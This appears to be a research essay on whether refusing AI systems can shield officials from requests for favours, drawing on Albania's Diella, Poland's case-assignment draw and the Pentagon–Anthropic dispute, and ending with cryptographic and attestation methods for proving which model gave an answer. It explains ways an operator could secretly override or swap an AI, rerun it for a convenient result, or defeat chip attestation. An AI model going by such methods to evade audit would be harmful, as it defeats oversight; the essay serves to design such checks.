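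In November the Constitutional Tribunal unanimously found, in *The Minister of Justice's Regulation amending the Regulation* (2025), that the order broke the law requiring a draw. The government disputed the Tribunal's legitimacy. In ministry slides from about a year after the change, the Polish government describes the new method as in use and says it receives hardly any complaints.

Whether or not Żurek's accusation is true, an honest predecessor would have had no good way to rebut it. A minister with a strict AI runs the same risk if nobody outside her ministry can check it. Her successor can claim she had a back door all along and use that as a reason to give the decisions back to officials.

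Critics of the new government soon accused it of bypassing the draw too. The law lets a duty judge take urgent cases, such as those a court must decide within 72 hours. In January 2026 the head of the National Council of the Judiciary said that a Warsaw court had changed its duty roster to give a particular judge an opposition politician's arrest warrant case, and that the case was not urgent enough to qualify. *ENA ma się zająć sędzia Ledzion*, the wPolityce report on this, comes from an outlet hostile to the government and contains allegations rather than findings. But the minister could get around her AI in a similar way if she were free to classify any road repair as urgent.

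### The three conditions compared

| | Could allies see the constraint at work? | Could the leader get around it secretly? | Could outsiders check? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Central banks in New Zealand and Canada | Yes, interest rates and inflation are public | Not by a formal order, but private persuasion was possible | Largely |
| IMF programmes | Mostly, where governments published the conditions | Sometimes, through influential donors | Partly, but not who had wanted the conditions |
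| Poland's case assignment | They could see the result of a draw | Nobody outside could rule it out | Only in part, even after the ministry described the algorithm |

The central banks come closest to meeting all three conditions, but they had the easiest task. A central bank announces one interest rate that the whole country can see, whereas a ministry of public works may award hundreds of contracts that few people follow. Poland's system is more like a procurement AI because it makes many small decisions that each matter greatly to a few people.

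These cases can't show how much the type of override mattered, because the institutions differed in many other ways. If nobody used an open override for decades, the publicity might have deterred every government that wanted to use it, or governments might rarely have wanted to. Telling which is true would require knowing how often finance ministers considered a directive and dropped the idea because it would be public. The cases also provide very little evidence about allies. A count of how often people asked Polish court officials for a particular judge before and after 2018 would be much better, but nobody seems to have made one.

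## AI presented as a barrier to favours: Albania's Diella

Albania's prime minister, Edi Rama, has probably come closer than any other leader to offering the tied-hands excuse in public. In September 2025 he announced that an AI system called Diella ("sun" in Albanian) would join his cabinet and take charge of public tenders. Arab News' *Experts question Albania's AI-generated minister* (2025) quoted him on one of its advantages: "she has no cousins, because cousins are a big issue in Albania". A cousin who wants a contract is in much the same position as the magnate.

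But if an AI does whatever officials tell it, it will favour their relatives as readily as they would, even though it has no cousins of its own. Rama also said that Diella would be immune to bribes, intimidation and favouritism, according to Tirana Times (2025). That comes closer to what a backer needs to know, but anyone who can have the software reconfigured doesn't need to bribe or intimidate it.

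### The promise and the decrees

At first, TheNigeriaLawyer reported, Rama promised that the government would entrust the AI with all decisions on public tenders, making them "100 per cent corruption-free". On 18 September the government played a recorded speech in parliament in which an avatar in traditional Albanian dress promised decisions free of favouritism and nepotism. It was unclear who had written the speech.

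Diella was not among the 16 cabinet members whom the president approved on 15 September, according to DW's *Edi Rama wants you to trust Diella, Albania's AI minister* (2025). Instead, the decree made Rama himself responsible for the "establishment and functioning of the virtual minister".

A junior minister could use the excuse with a backer by saying that the prime minister's office runs the AI and she has no say in it, but Rama couldn't tell his own backers that, because the decree names him.

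Diella was already in use as an assistant on e-Albania, the government's portal for public services, where it started in January 2025. The National Agency for the Information Society (AKSHI, from its Albanian initials) built it with technology from Microsoft and OpenAI. By September it had handled 972,000 interactions, and 36,000 documents carried its digital seal, according to government figures in JavaNews' *Padia e PD kundër ministres Diella, Gjykata Kushtetuese tërhiqet për vendim*. Contractors have little reason to seek favours from a system that helps people find certificates.

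### A minister without tenders

A month after the announcement, the government had published nothing about Diella's training data, code or human supervision. An IT specialist told DW that Diella was "just a chatbot".

The Balkan Investigative Reporting Network (BIRN) found that Diella's role in tenders was still unclear a year after the announcement. The head of Albania's procurement agency told BIRN that the project was still in development and that its managers had only just finished drafting the technical specifications, according to ABC Color's *Diella, la "ministra" de IA contra la corrupción, envuelta en un escándalo* (2026). Developers normally write specifications before they start building, so the part of Diella that would handle bids may barely have existed.

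Rama had given a different impression in a speech, published by the Albanian Government, for the thirtieth anniversary of Albania's procurement system. He said the country was at "an advanced stage" of moving the entire process to AI, with humans no longer involved in much of the work. The economy minister was more cautious. She aimed to bring AI into procurement by the autumn of the following year, according to the Media and Information Agency's notice *Inteligjenca artificiale në prokurimet publike*. The notice is undated, so the year could be 2026 or 2027.

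In mid-November 2026 Rama announced that a second AI system, Gjoni, would join Diella and work on a range of procurement processes. In the remarks quoted in Albeu's *After "Diella," "Gjoni" is created*, he still described the two systems' work as something in the future.

The delay doesn't show that Rama was insincere, because large software projects often run late. A government that let AI score bids before anyone had written down how it should work would deserve more criticism than a slow one. Andi Hoxhaj, a legal scholar at King's College London, told El País' *Albania, el laboratorio de Europa* in early 2026 that it was too soon to evaluate Diella properly. He also described a narrower job for it, detecting irregularities among bidders and checking whether they qualify to compete.

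But the announcement and the working system could have separate effects. The promise alone got Rama immediate worldwide attention while he was trying to persuade the European Union (EU) that Albania was fit to join by 2030. He would need a working system, though, to put off someone who wants a road contract next month.

### The investigation of AKSHI

In December 2025, Albania's special anti-corruption prosecutors (SPAK) had AKSHI's director and deputy director put under house arrest. They suspected both women of belonging to a criminal group that manipulated the agency's tenders, according to Tirana Times' *AKSHI Director Arrested in Major Corruption Probe* (2025). Proto Thema's *Χιονοστιβάδα αποκαλύψεων στην Αλβανία* (2026) reported that by September 2026 the investigation covered 19 tenders with a combined budget of about €59 million. Both women deny the accusations and no longer hold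 their posts.

None of this is evidence against the software. Diella's development was not among the suspect tenders, according to IntelliNews' *Agency behind Albania's AI minister faces corruption investigation* (2026), which summarised work by the Organized Crime and Corruption Reporting Project. ABC Color also reported no sign that anyone had used Diella for wrongdoing. As of August 2026, prosecutors had charged the two officials but had not indicted anyone.

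The case bears on who could override a future Diella, because the agency under investigation for rigging tenders also runs the system meant to prevent rigging. A New York Times report, republished in Alfapress' *Diella's creators accused of corruption*, raised the question of whether someone could program the AI to ignore certain evidence of corruption. Hoxhaj answered that "only time will tell".

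Prosecutors say the group used violence and intimidation to make competing companies withdraw their appeals, some of which could have changed the ranking of the bids. They suspect that one technology entrepreneur was kidnapped and threatened with death over appeals against more than a dozen tenders.

If the allegations are true, even an honest AI would have done little to stop this part of the scheme. It could have scored every bid correctly, but it could not have known why a company had dropped its complaint. Similarly, when court cases were assigned in Poland, officials could release a judge from her cases before a fair draw.

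### What the Constitutional Court decided

The opposition Democratic Party asked the Constitutional Court to strike down the parts of the decrees that mention Diella. It argued that the president had created a new ministerial structure and given the prime minister responsibilities that have no basis in the constitution or the law. The court rejected the request, which came from 39 members of parliament, on 8 October 2026 (Albanian Daily News, *Albania's Constitutional Court Rejects Opposition Bid to Overturn 'Diella' Appointment*, 2026).

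The court published its reasons on 9 November. It held that the disputed passages concern one person, the prime minister, and set no general rules that it could review. It also held that the members of parliament had no standing to bring a dispute over powers that were not theirs. The court therefore did not examine the merits of the opposition's complaint, according to 24 Ore's *Zbardhet vendimi për "Diellën"* (2026). Two judges dissented, arguing that a minister must be a natural person, who can bear political and legal responsibility, and that presenting Diella as a minister was more than a matter of image.

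According to Radio Nacional's *Rrëzimi i kërkesës për shfuqizimin e "Diellës", Kushtetuesja zbardh vendimin* (2026), the court's majority described Diella as an AI platform with no legal personality and no capacity to act independently, used to process tender data faster. Responsibility for anything done with it stays with the official or body that holds the legal power. The court added that technology cannot justify avoiding responsibility.

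An Albanian official's defence that "the AI decided" would therefore fail in court, whether or not it was true. The ruling doesn't cover what officials tell friends in private, but a friend who had read about it would know that the country's highest constitutional authority regards Diella as a tool that officials use.

An honest minister might find a better excuse in the same passage, one that does not depend on the AI refusing anything. She could say, "If this tender is corrupt, I will be held responsible, whatever the computer did."

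The court also wants institutions to be able to suspend an AI system when there is a risk that someone has manipulated or compromised its data. This is sensible, but it means a lawful system needs an off switch, and an official who could quietly suspend the AI until after the award would have a secret override.

### Refusals and control

On the first of the three conditions, there seems to be no report of Diella declining an official's instruction. It had no established role in tenders, so it could hardly have refused to rig one.

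Even the planned version of Diella might not have the power to refuse anything. Rama promised early on that the AI would make all the decisions, but in the anniversary speech he said that the "competent commission" would continue to make the final one, using information from Diella. The officials on the commission can disagree with the AI, so a backer can go to them and get what he wants without the AI's approval.

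How much this weakens the excuse depends on who can see Diella's ranking. Suppose Diella ranks a competitor first and the commission chooses the magnate's firm. If the ministry has to publish the ranking and the commission's reasons beside the decision, the override is public and the competitor will notice. If only the commission sees the ranking, its members can ignore it and tell the competitor that the AI preferred someone else.

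Diella does badly on the second condition, control. AKSHI operates it and, as Anliker wrote in a Swiss newspaper, reports directly to the prime minister. The politician who would offer the excuse therefore directly supervises the organisation that can change the AI. Diella may have some refusals that AKSHI cannot easily remove, since OpenAI's models are trained to decline certain requests. But nobody has shown that the models would refuse to give a bid a subtly unfair score, and whoever writes the system prompt could probably describe the task so that nothing looked wrong.

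Kayser-Bril went further in *AI avatars have been in politics for a decade*, arguing that Diella could make corruption easier. Collusion between officials and bidders is risky because people have to arrange it and may leave evidence. If a system that nobody can audit picks the winners, someone could rig the result for favoured firms without leaving a trace, by altering its code or adding misleading examples to its training data. Kayser-Bril offered no evidence that anyone in Albania had done this or planned to, and the warning applies only if the system stays closed to outsiders.

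### The government's case for auditing

Rama's reply to this kind of worry is that the system will be open to inspection. In the anniversary speech he promised that every step would be "fully auditable", that the process would still meet all legal documentation requirements, and that anyone could review it by hand. When he announced Gjoni, he predicted that losing bidders would at first want to check every page, but that people would later come to believe in "rightful winners and deserving losers".

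This plan is better than it may sound, because a losing bidder knows the trade and badly wants to find a mistake. If the criteria, bids and scores are all open to her, she can redo the sums without knowing anything about the AI. Tampering with the model would not matter much, because she could spot a wrong score. Rama also seems right that belief would have to come from experience, as people who expected cheating checked and found none.

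But hand-checking catches only some problems. It works well for a price or a missing certificate, but less well for a score of 7 out of 10 for "quality of methodology", where the AI and an honest expert might differ by a point or two. It also would not show whether somebody had run the scoring several times and kept a convenient result. The bidder would need to see her competitors' offers, parts of which may be commercial secrets. Relying on losing bidders to check the results also seems risky, because prosecutors in the AKSHI case think that some of them were frightened into silence.

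The promise of auditing is still mostly about the future. Georg Neumann of the Open Contracting Partnership, which campaigns for transparent procurement, said there had been "very little transparency" about what the AI presents, according to DESIblitz. An ally who, as in the earlier model, starts out not knowing whether an override exists has so far seen nothing that would stop him asking for favours.

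### Other reasons an Albanian minister could give

While its role was still undecided, Diella can't have contributed much to any progress in Albania's procurement. Rama cited an assessment by Sigma, a joint programme of the EU and the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), which ranked Albania's procurement system first in the Western Balkans. Neumann's organisation also acknowledges recent improvements. But ABC Color noted that irregularities in procurement keep appearing in the European Commission's annual reports on Albania.

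One of the reforms may give ministers a stronger excuse than the AI does. Rama said in the same speech that the government had moved procurement from ministries and main agencies to a Central Purchasing Operator. A minister of public works could now truthfully tell her backer that her ministry no longer runs the tender, and he could check this by looking at whose name is on the notice. Either of them might still call someone at the operator, so the reform partly moves the pressure elsewhere, as McCallum argued about central banks, but it also adds a person who can refuse her.

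The risk of prosecution gives ministers another excuse for refusing favours. SPAK, the prosecutors' office, has opened cases against current and former ministers, members of parliament and mayors, and courts have convicted several of them. A minister can tell a contractor that they could both go to prison, and any contractor can verify that risk from the newspapers. The excuse holds even if the minister could rig the tender. Hoxhaj noted that the government had not interfered in the AKSHI investigation, which counts in its favour.

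Politicians can still weaken this deterrent. SPAK accused Rama's deputy prime minister, who was also responsible for infrastructure, of violating equality in public tenders. In February 2026 Rama was resisting a request for parliament to lift her immunity, according to El País. A politician may have principled reasons to resist such a request, and the accusation doesn't establish her guilt. But a backer might conclude that people close enough to the prime minister have some protection, and ask for his road contract after all.

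### An anti-corruption AI that officials switched off

China has had a system, known as Zero Trust, that looked for corruption among officials. In 2019 the South China Morning Post reported that local governments had switched it off in many places.

Unlike Diella, Zero Trust was meant to find misconduct, so it had no need to refuse instructions. It could deter favours only through fear of discovery, and only while it was running. An official who expected his county to drop the system could wait until then to grant the favour.

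The report is more than seven years old, and some of those places may have restored the system or replaced it. It also does not establish how far officials acted to protect themselves, since an administration might abandon software because it makes too many false accusations or cannot legally be connected to private records. A contractor deciding whether to ask for a favour would not need to know the officials' motives, only that the people under scrutiny could get it stopped and whether anyone would punish them for doing so.

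## When a government rejects an AI that refuses: the Pentagon and Anthropic

In 2026 the US Department of War (the Trump administration's name for the Department of Defense, or Pentagon) also began removing an AI that it found inconvenient. The AI was Claude, a family of models from the American company Anthropic, and the department was removing it because the company would not permit every lawful use of it. This time many of the reasons came out in court, and two courts had to consider what it means for a government to depend on an AI that can refuse.

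### What the Pentagon asked for

US defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. From March 2025 the Pentagon used Claude Gov, a set of models for national security customers. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Claude Gov's terms of use were looser than the commercial ones, allowing offensive cyber operations, for example, but they always banned mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. Despite the bans, the Pentagon gave Anthropic a top secret clearance and, in July 2025, an agreement worth up to $200 million.

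That autumn the department told Anthropic to drop every restriction and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept the two bans. On 24 February 2026 Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. Hegseth called the company's concerns "understandable" but said that the department had many other vendors who had never raised them and "would never hold any veto power" over the department. He gave Anthropic three days to agree. Otherwise he would declare the company a supply-chain risk and shut it out of defence work, or perhaps use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the limits.

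Amodei refused. On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and in early March Hegseth formally designated the company a supply-chain risk under two laws.

### The case for each side

The department's main argument was that an AI that can refuse is unreliable. If officers plan an operation around it and it declines to help halfway through, people may die before anyone finds another way to do the work. Hegseth also argued that decisions about war belong to the president and the voters, not to "unelected tech executives". Voters can remove a president who misuses AI, but they can't remove Amodei.

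The department also denied wanting either use that Anthropic had banned. Its spokesman, Sean Parnell, pointed out that mass surveillance of Americans is illegal and said the department did not want autonomous weapons without human involvement (Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*). The department may still have opposed the bans because a phrase like "mass surveillance" is vague, and it did not want a company deciding what the phrase covered during an operation. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, who supported the department in court, made a related argument about uncertainty when a vendor "reserves control over lawful military uses" (Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*).

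Anthropic accepted that the Pentagon makes military decisions, and it offered to help move the work to another vendor. But it said its models were not yet reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, where a mistake could be grave. On surveillance, it argued that AI makes things possible that existing law "was not written to address". If that is right, a promise to stay within the law rules out less surveillance than it seems to.

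The disagreement therefore depends partly on how far the law has kept up with AI. People who trust Congress and the courts to catch abuses will see little need for a vendor's limits, but anyone who thinks the law is years behind will want limits, even from an unelected company.

### One designation falls and the other stands

On 27 August Judge Rita Lin struck down the designation under one of the laws, which covers the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage or subvert a system. She read that law as applying to covert acts, not to a company that argues openly about contract terms. She found that the government had punished Anthropic for criticising it. One of her reasons was that an under secretary emailed Amodei the day after the formal designation to say the two sides were "very close" to a deal, which is hard to reconcile with a fear of sabotage. She did not dispute that the department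 could choose another vendor.

The other law, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act, refers to "any person" who may sabotage a product or "otherwise manipulate" it in a way that denies or disrupts its function. Anthropic argued that "manipulate" must mean malicious manipulation. Two of the three judges in the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026) disagreed and upheld the designation on 25 September.

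In its petition for a rehearing, Anthropic quotes the majority as defining "manipulate" as "arrange, operate, or control" (The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*). Under that definition, training Claude to decline certain tasks is manipulation, whatever the motive. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that manipulation was a "certainty", not just a risk, though he accepted that the company had "noble intentions" (RedState's *DC Circuit Backs Pentagon in AI Showdown With Anthropic* (2026)).

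In deciding whether the department's fears were reasonable, the majority relied on two incidents, according to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026). Claude had declined to answer researchers' questions at one agency, and there had been a dispute over whether the contract allowed the department to use Claude in a particular operation.

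Neither incident is strong evidence that Claude Gov would fail in battle. The agency, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), was using the commercial model, and Anthropic worked with the government to resolve the problem. The under secretary said that an Anthropic executive had questioned Claude's use in the operation when talking to a software vendor, but Amodei told the department before the designation that the company had no objection.

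But the majority relied on more than past incidents. The government had first claimed that Anthropic could disable or alter Claude in the middle of an operation, but later dropped the claim. Once the department has a model, Anthropic cannot see how anyone uses it, change it or shut it down. The majority found it enough that Anthropic had trained the model and could in theory supply updates (Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026)). A refusal learned in training might, after all, first appear in a situation that nobody had tested.

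Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She thought Congress meant subversive or deceptive interference, not a company openly enforcing known limits on its own product.

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). The court had not announced a decision by 20 November, when Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicted that it would probably take the case. Meanwhile, a department spokesperson told MeriTalk that the department "has ceased the use of Anthropic products".

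### The model's refusals and the contract's limits

It would be easy to conclude that the Pentagon dropped Claude because Claude refused to spy on Americans or fire weapons. But the two bans were terms in a contract. Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing them and could not see whether the department obeyed. The evidence that Judge Lin accepted describes three kinds of protection, which differ between the commercial and government versions:

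| | Commercial Claude | Claude Gov | Could it stop a Claude Gov user? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | The model learns to decline some requests | The model is trained too, but tailored to government work | Yes, if the request is one it declines |
| Live safeguards | They detect harmful use and sometimes intervene | They record risk scores, which Anthropic cannot see | No |
| Usage policy | Anthropic's general terms | Fewer limits, plus the two bans | No, it only makes the use a breach of contract |

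Suppose the minister of public works had bought an AI on terms like these, with a clause against rigging tenders. If she told her backer that the vendor forbids it, he could reply that the vendor would never know. Only a refusal trained into the AI would keep her from using it to rig a tender, but neither case tested whether Claude would refuse to favour a friend's bid.

The dispute produced public evidence of an AI declining government users' requests, which Albania's Diella has not. The department complained about the refusals in court, and Anthropic agreed that it trains Claude to decline some tasks, so a backer would not have to take a politician's word for it. But the backer would also learn that, in the CDC's case, the refusals stopped after the customer complained.

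Because Anthropic cannot access a model after delivery, a trained refusal should also be somewhat harder to undo than a backer might expect. If he suggested that the minister ask the developer to relax the AI before Friday, she could truthfully say that the developer has no access to it. She might still have to explain why her own staff couldn't change its instructions.

The department wanted to be sure that Claude would never refuse a lawful order, while the backer wants to know whether the same model, used as the procurement AI, always refuses an improper one. Testing the model on a sample of requests would help with both questions but wouldn't settle either.

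### Refusals that vendor and customer can adjust

Anthropic has openly adjusted Claude for government customers. When it announced Claude Gov in June 2025, it advertised that the models refuse less when working with classified information. PJ Media's *Claude’s Ethical Limits Just Lost to Pentagon Procurement Law* (2026), a commentary that favours the department, reports that Claude had refused some requests involving threat assessments, classified documents and intercepted material describing violence, and that Anthropic developed Claude Gov to handle more of these requests.

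These changes are sensible. Analysts who study terrorists' messages need an AI that will read them, and disease researchers have to ask about dangerous diseases. But the changes also show that a government customer can get a model that refuses less than the public one. If the magnate saw the developer's commercial chatbot decline to help rig a tender, he would learn little about whether the ministry's version would do the same.

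Suppose the ministry's fraud investigators ask the AI how someone might tailor a tender to suit one firm, and it declines because the question sounds corrupt. They complain, and the developer makes the model more willing to discuss bid rigging. Everyone involved had good reasons for the change, but it might also help an official who wants to rig a bid. The developer could avoid some of this by letting the AI explain such schemes without letting it alter a bid's score, but that requires the developer to consider that the minister, its customer, might be corrupt.

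A vendor can grant an exception without changing the model. Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated for the department, said Anthropic's leaders told him in December 2025 that the department would have to call the company in real time for an exception to one of the two bans. Michael presented this as alarming, and it would be for a commander. It would also weaken the excuse of a minister who says the AI won't let her do what a backer wants, because the backer will ask her to call the vendor. The backer would have less hope of getting an exception if the vendor published every one it granted.

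### Replacing the model

Training an AI to refuse cannot stop a customer from buying a different one. The Pentagon eventually used this override, and its speed depended on how deeply each agency had built Claude into its systems. On the day of Trump's order, the General Services Administration told agencies that it was immediately suspending Anthropic's models on its shared AI platform, and the government's personnel office blocked access to Claude. The Treasury had removed the models by the end of the following week. The military gave itself about six months, and a law firm's note on Mondaq (2026) lists the military's deadline for ending all Anthropic-related activities as 30 September, nearly seven months after the designation.

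If the minister's staff can choose from a menu of AI models, she could replace a strict one in a few minutes, so "the AI won't do it" would be a poor excuse. The excuse would be better if her ministry had to spend months testing and approving each new model, because most tenders would close before a replacement was approved.

The Pentagon replaced Claude everywhere it could, which was expensive and impossible to hide. Hegseth himself had praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities". A minister who wanted to do one friend, a magnate, a favour could instead leave the strict AI in charge of 200 tenders and use a more compliant model for the magnate's. The bidders see only the scores, so the override would stay secret unless someone could prove which model produced them. The other 200 tenders would also make her excuse more believable.

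To replace a strict supplier, a government also needs a more permissive one. Hegseth ordered in January that every contract for AI services should allow "any lawful use", and he said other vendors had not objected. OpenAI announced an agreement with the Pentagon within hours of the break with Anthropic. In a staff memo that the press later published, Amodei dismissed the "safety layer" in that agreement as "safety theater". His company competes with OpenAI and had just lost the customer, so the memo is weak evidence of what OpenAI agreed to.

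Signing such a clause also doesn't remove the refusals already trained into a vendor's model, whether OpenAI's or Anthropic's. But when several vendors compete, a leader can choose the least strict one and is bound only by what that vendor's model refuses to do. A law requiring the same refusals from every AI the government buys would help, though the leader's own party might have the votes to repeal it.

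The Defense Production Act would have been a more direct way to force Anthropic to change, but Hegseth either decided against using it or never reached that stage. A small country probably has no comparable power over a foreign developer, so its minister would be more likely to switch suppliers than to force one to change.

### How the override became public

From 4 December to late February, Amodei and Michael exchanged emails and draft contract language in private, although the press had learned of the dispute by January. If Anthropic had accepted the department's terms in December, there would have been no lawsuit and nobody outside would have read the emails. Outsiders could have learned from Hegseth's January memo that the department wanted fewer limits, but not which limits Anthropic had given up.

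The override became public because Anthropic objected and Trump and Hegseth then denounced the company on social media. Lin thought the evidence made it plausible that officials "would have quietly made a deal" with Anthropic after punishing it in public. A backer would hope for such a deal. The excuse would still sound true to everyone else, because Anthropic had refused publicly.

Anthropic estimated that the designation and associated bans that followed its objection could cut its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars, at least ten times the maximum value of its agreement with the department. Trade associations told Lin that their members feared similar treatment. The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer argues that the D.C. Circuit's ruling makes it easier for the government to act against contractors it dislikes, and asks whether a logistics firm that won't send staff into a war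 zone without protection might now count as a supply-chain risk.

The law behind that ruling concerns national security, so it would not apply to a road tender. But a vendor deciding whether to expose an official's request would notice what happened to the last vendor that argued with the government in public. A software contractor that earns most of its income from the minister's department would have even more reason to keep quiet. A backer may therefore expect most vendors to comply with such requests, and he will seldom hear about those that do.

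### A dispute about war, not favours

The Pentagon wanted an AI that its own people could use for anything lawful. This is some evidence for Forethought's expectation that many leaders will push for AI that obeys them, but it doesn't show that leaders want AI to obey their friends. Rigging a tender is illegal, so a government could insist on "all lawful uses" and still welcome an AI that refuses to do it, though the clause itself wouldn't make the AI refuse.

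A refusal is also much more dangerous in war. If Claude stopped in the middle of an operation, soldiers could be killed, whereas a procurement AI that wrongly refuses to change a score causes a delay and some irritation. The same official could reasonably want an AI that obeys in combat but can refuse orders in procurement.

Nobody in either case seems to have asked for a personal favour or used Claude as an excuse for refusing one. Courts also see only the arrangements that break down, because a government that is content with an AI's refusals has no reason to sue or to announce that it is content. Even this department accepted the two bans from the start and praised Claude's work while they were in force.

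The dispute may have made the excuse harder to use in Washington, though. Hegseth said publicly that no vendor would have a veto over his department, so a defence contractor who wanted a favour would not believe him if he blamed a vendor. Katsas's opinion may also weaken the excuse, because it leaves the balance between unreliable and unrestrained military AI to the president and the secretary. An official who can legally remove an AI that refuses has in effect chosen to keep it, like a Canadian finance minister who dislikes the central bank's policy but issues no directive.

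Better evidence would come from officials who asked a vendor to make its AI refuse some of their own requests. The Pentagon's purchasing offices would be a good place to look, since they award large contracts to firms with friends in politics. Hegseth's demand for an AI that does whatever is lawful doesn't tell us whether those offices' staff would welcome one that refused a senator's request.

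## Cryptography and hardware: proving which model gave the answer

The minister could run 200 tenders through a strict AI and the magnate's through a compliant one, and the bidders would see only scores. To prevent this, someone outside the ministry must be able to tell which model produced each score. Cryptographers have been working on nearly the same problem for commercial reasons. A company that pays to use a large AI model over the internet receives only text, and a dishonest provider could save money by running a smaller model. Their methods could also let an outsider check that a refusal came from the model and instructions that the government had announced.

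### From a published code to a checked refusal

The check has four steps:

1. Before the tender opens, the ministry publishes a commitment, a short code that fixes the model's weights and its system prompt.
2. The AI receives the bids and an official's instructions, and it answers.
3. The system attaches evidence that ties this answer to the published code.
4. An outsider who has the code, the input, the answer and the evidence checks that they fit together, possibly years later.

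The code comes from a hash function, which turns a file of any size into a short string of characters. Changing one weight or one word of the prompt gives a completely different code, and nobody knows a practical way to make a second file with the same code. The ministry can split a very large file into pieces, hash each piece, hash the results in pairs, and continue until one code is left. This structure, a Merkle tree, lets the ministry show later that a piece belongs to the file without revealing the rest. With a million pieces, it needs to supply only about 20 other codes.

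A system prompt is short enough that an outsider could guess its wording and test each guess against the hash. The ministry can prevent this by adding a long random number to the prompt before hashing it.

Suppose an official asks the AI to raise the score of the magnate's firm from 71 to 91, and the AI declines. An auditor receives the request, the refusal and the evidence, and finds that they match the code from before the tender. If an IT contractor had rewritten the system prompt that morning to permit such changes, the evidence would not match. The auditor would know that something had changed, but not what or why.

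The auditor must not get the code from the ministry on the day of the check, because the ministry could then replace the code and the model together. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026), a proof system described below, assumes a public registry that publishes the code when the model is released. A government could print the code in its official gazette and give copies to the bidders and the foreign lender.

The auditor also has to know exactly what officials asked the AI. Solberg requires the checker to have the whole input, including any system prompt, because hidden instructions in front of a text would make the proof apply to a different input. A losing bidder could check that her own bid appeared unaltered in the input, but she could not normally see her competitors' bids, so an auditor would have to check those.

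A ministry with an honest model could still run it repeatedly and keep the answer it likes, as an official could have done with Poland's draw for judges. AI models often choose among likely words at random, so the same bid may score 71 on one run and 74 on the next. In Sable, the checker supplies a number that helps fix these random choices, so running the model again on the same input gives the same answer. The ministry could still refuse to answer until it received a number it liked, so the checker has to count refusals. The ministry could instead set the model to always choose the likeliest word, which would remove the randomness, but officials could still try different wordings.

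### Secure chips and the people who hold them

Remote attestation relies on a chip that contains a secret signing key from its manufacturer. As the machine starts, it hashes each piece of software before running it, and the chip signs the list of hashes. The software can then hash the weights and system prompt it loads, and sign each answer with a key that stays inside a protected part of the machine. An auditor checks the manufacturer's certificate, compares the hashes with the published ones, and concludes that this software, with these weights and this prompt, produced the answer.

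Confidential computing adds little overhead because the model runs almost normally. It can handle long documents, and the weights can stay secret if the machine decrypts them only in its protected area. Anthropic's *Confidential Inference via Trusted Virtual Machines* presents the method as a way to protect both model weights and users' data.

But the auditor has to trust the chip. According to *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026), this includes trusting the manufacturer's master keys, the chip's built-in software, and its resistance to leaks through side channels such as timing or power use. Attestation also limits the choice of hardware, since not every AI chip supports it.

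Researchers with physical access to servers have broken attestation on secure processors from Intel and AMD. An attacker who does this can sign a convincing but false statement about which software a server is running. Chip makers generally do not promise that their processors will resist attackers who can open the machine.

This risk may be acceptable to a company that rents computers from a large cloud provider, because the provider has little reason to attack its own machines. But in the contract case the operator is the state, and the minister's officials, whom the auditor is worried about, hold the keys to the server room.

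Attestation could still make an override harder to keep secret, because the minister would need specialists to attack the chip, and any of them could later talk to a journalist. For a single road contract, she would probably look for an easier way. If the magnate wanted control of every tender for ten years, the attack might be worth it. Attestation would be more convincing if the machines were in a building the government did not control.

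### Proving the computation

A cryptographic proof of the computation is equally reliable no matter who holds the machine. Even an operator who owns the building, the chips and the software has only a negligible chance of producing a valid proof for an answer the model did not give.

The simplest version of the idea is a way to check multiplication. Most of the work in a language model consists of multiplying large tables of numbers, called matrices. Suppose the operator claims that C is the product of A and B, each with 5,120 rows and columns. Redoing the multiplication in the ordinary way takes about 134 billion individual multiplications. The checker can instead pick a random column of numbers, r, after the operator has fixed C, and test whether

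A(Br) = Cr.

This takes about 79 million multiplications, and a wrong C will almost certainly fail, because the operator did not know r when choosing it.

Sable uses a more powerful relative of this test, the sumcheck protocol. The operator commits to the model's intermediate values and claims a result for a very long sum over them. In each round, the operator sends a short formula and the checker replies with a random number, which reduces the claim to a smaller one. After n rounds, only one value is left to check. If the formulas have degree at most d and the random numbers come from a set of size F, a false claim passes with probability at most nd/F. In Sable, F is about 2¹²⁴, so 24 rounds of degree 3 would let a false claim through with probability at most 72 in 2¹²⁴. The weakest part of the proof has an error probability of about 2⁻¹⁰³ per attempt, or one in 10³¹.

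The operator does not need a live checker, because it can derive each "random" number by hashing everything it has sent so far. Changing an earlier message changes every later number, so the operator can't choose convenient ones. The result is a file that an auditor, a court or a losing bidder can check at any time.

A zero-knowledge proof shows the checker that some weights match the published code and produce this answer, without revealing the weights.

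### Why ordinary AI arithmetic gets in the way

AI models normally use floating-point numbers, which keep a limited number of digits and are rounded after each step, so the result can depend on the order of the steps. Suppose a computer keeps three digits and adds 1,000, 4 and 4. If it adds 1,000 and 4 first, it rounds 1,004 down to 1,000, and the same happens when it adds the other 4, so the result is 1,000. If it adds the two 4s first, it gets 8, then adds 1,000 and rounds 1,008 up to 1,010.

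A graphics processor adds thousands of numbers at once, in an order that can depend on the software and on how many other requests it is handling. Changing the order can slightly change the total because of rounding. When two words are almost equally likely, that small difference may change which one the model picks, and every later word then depends on that choice. An honest ministry could therefore fail to reproduce its own AI's answer.

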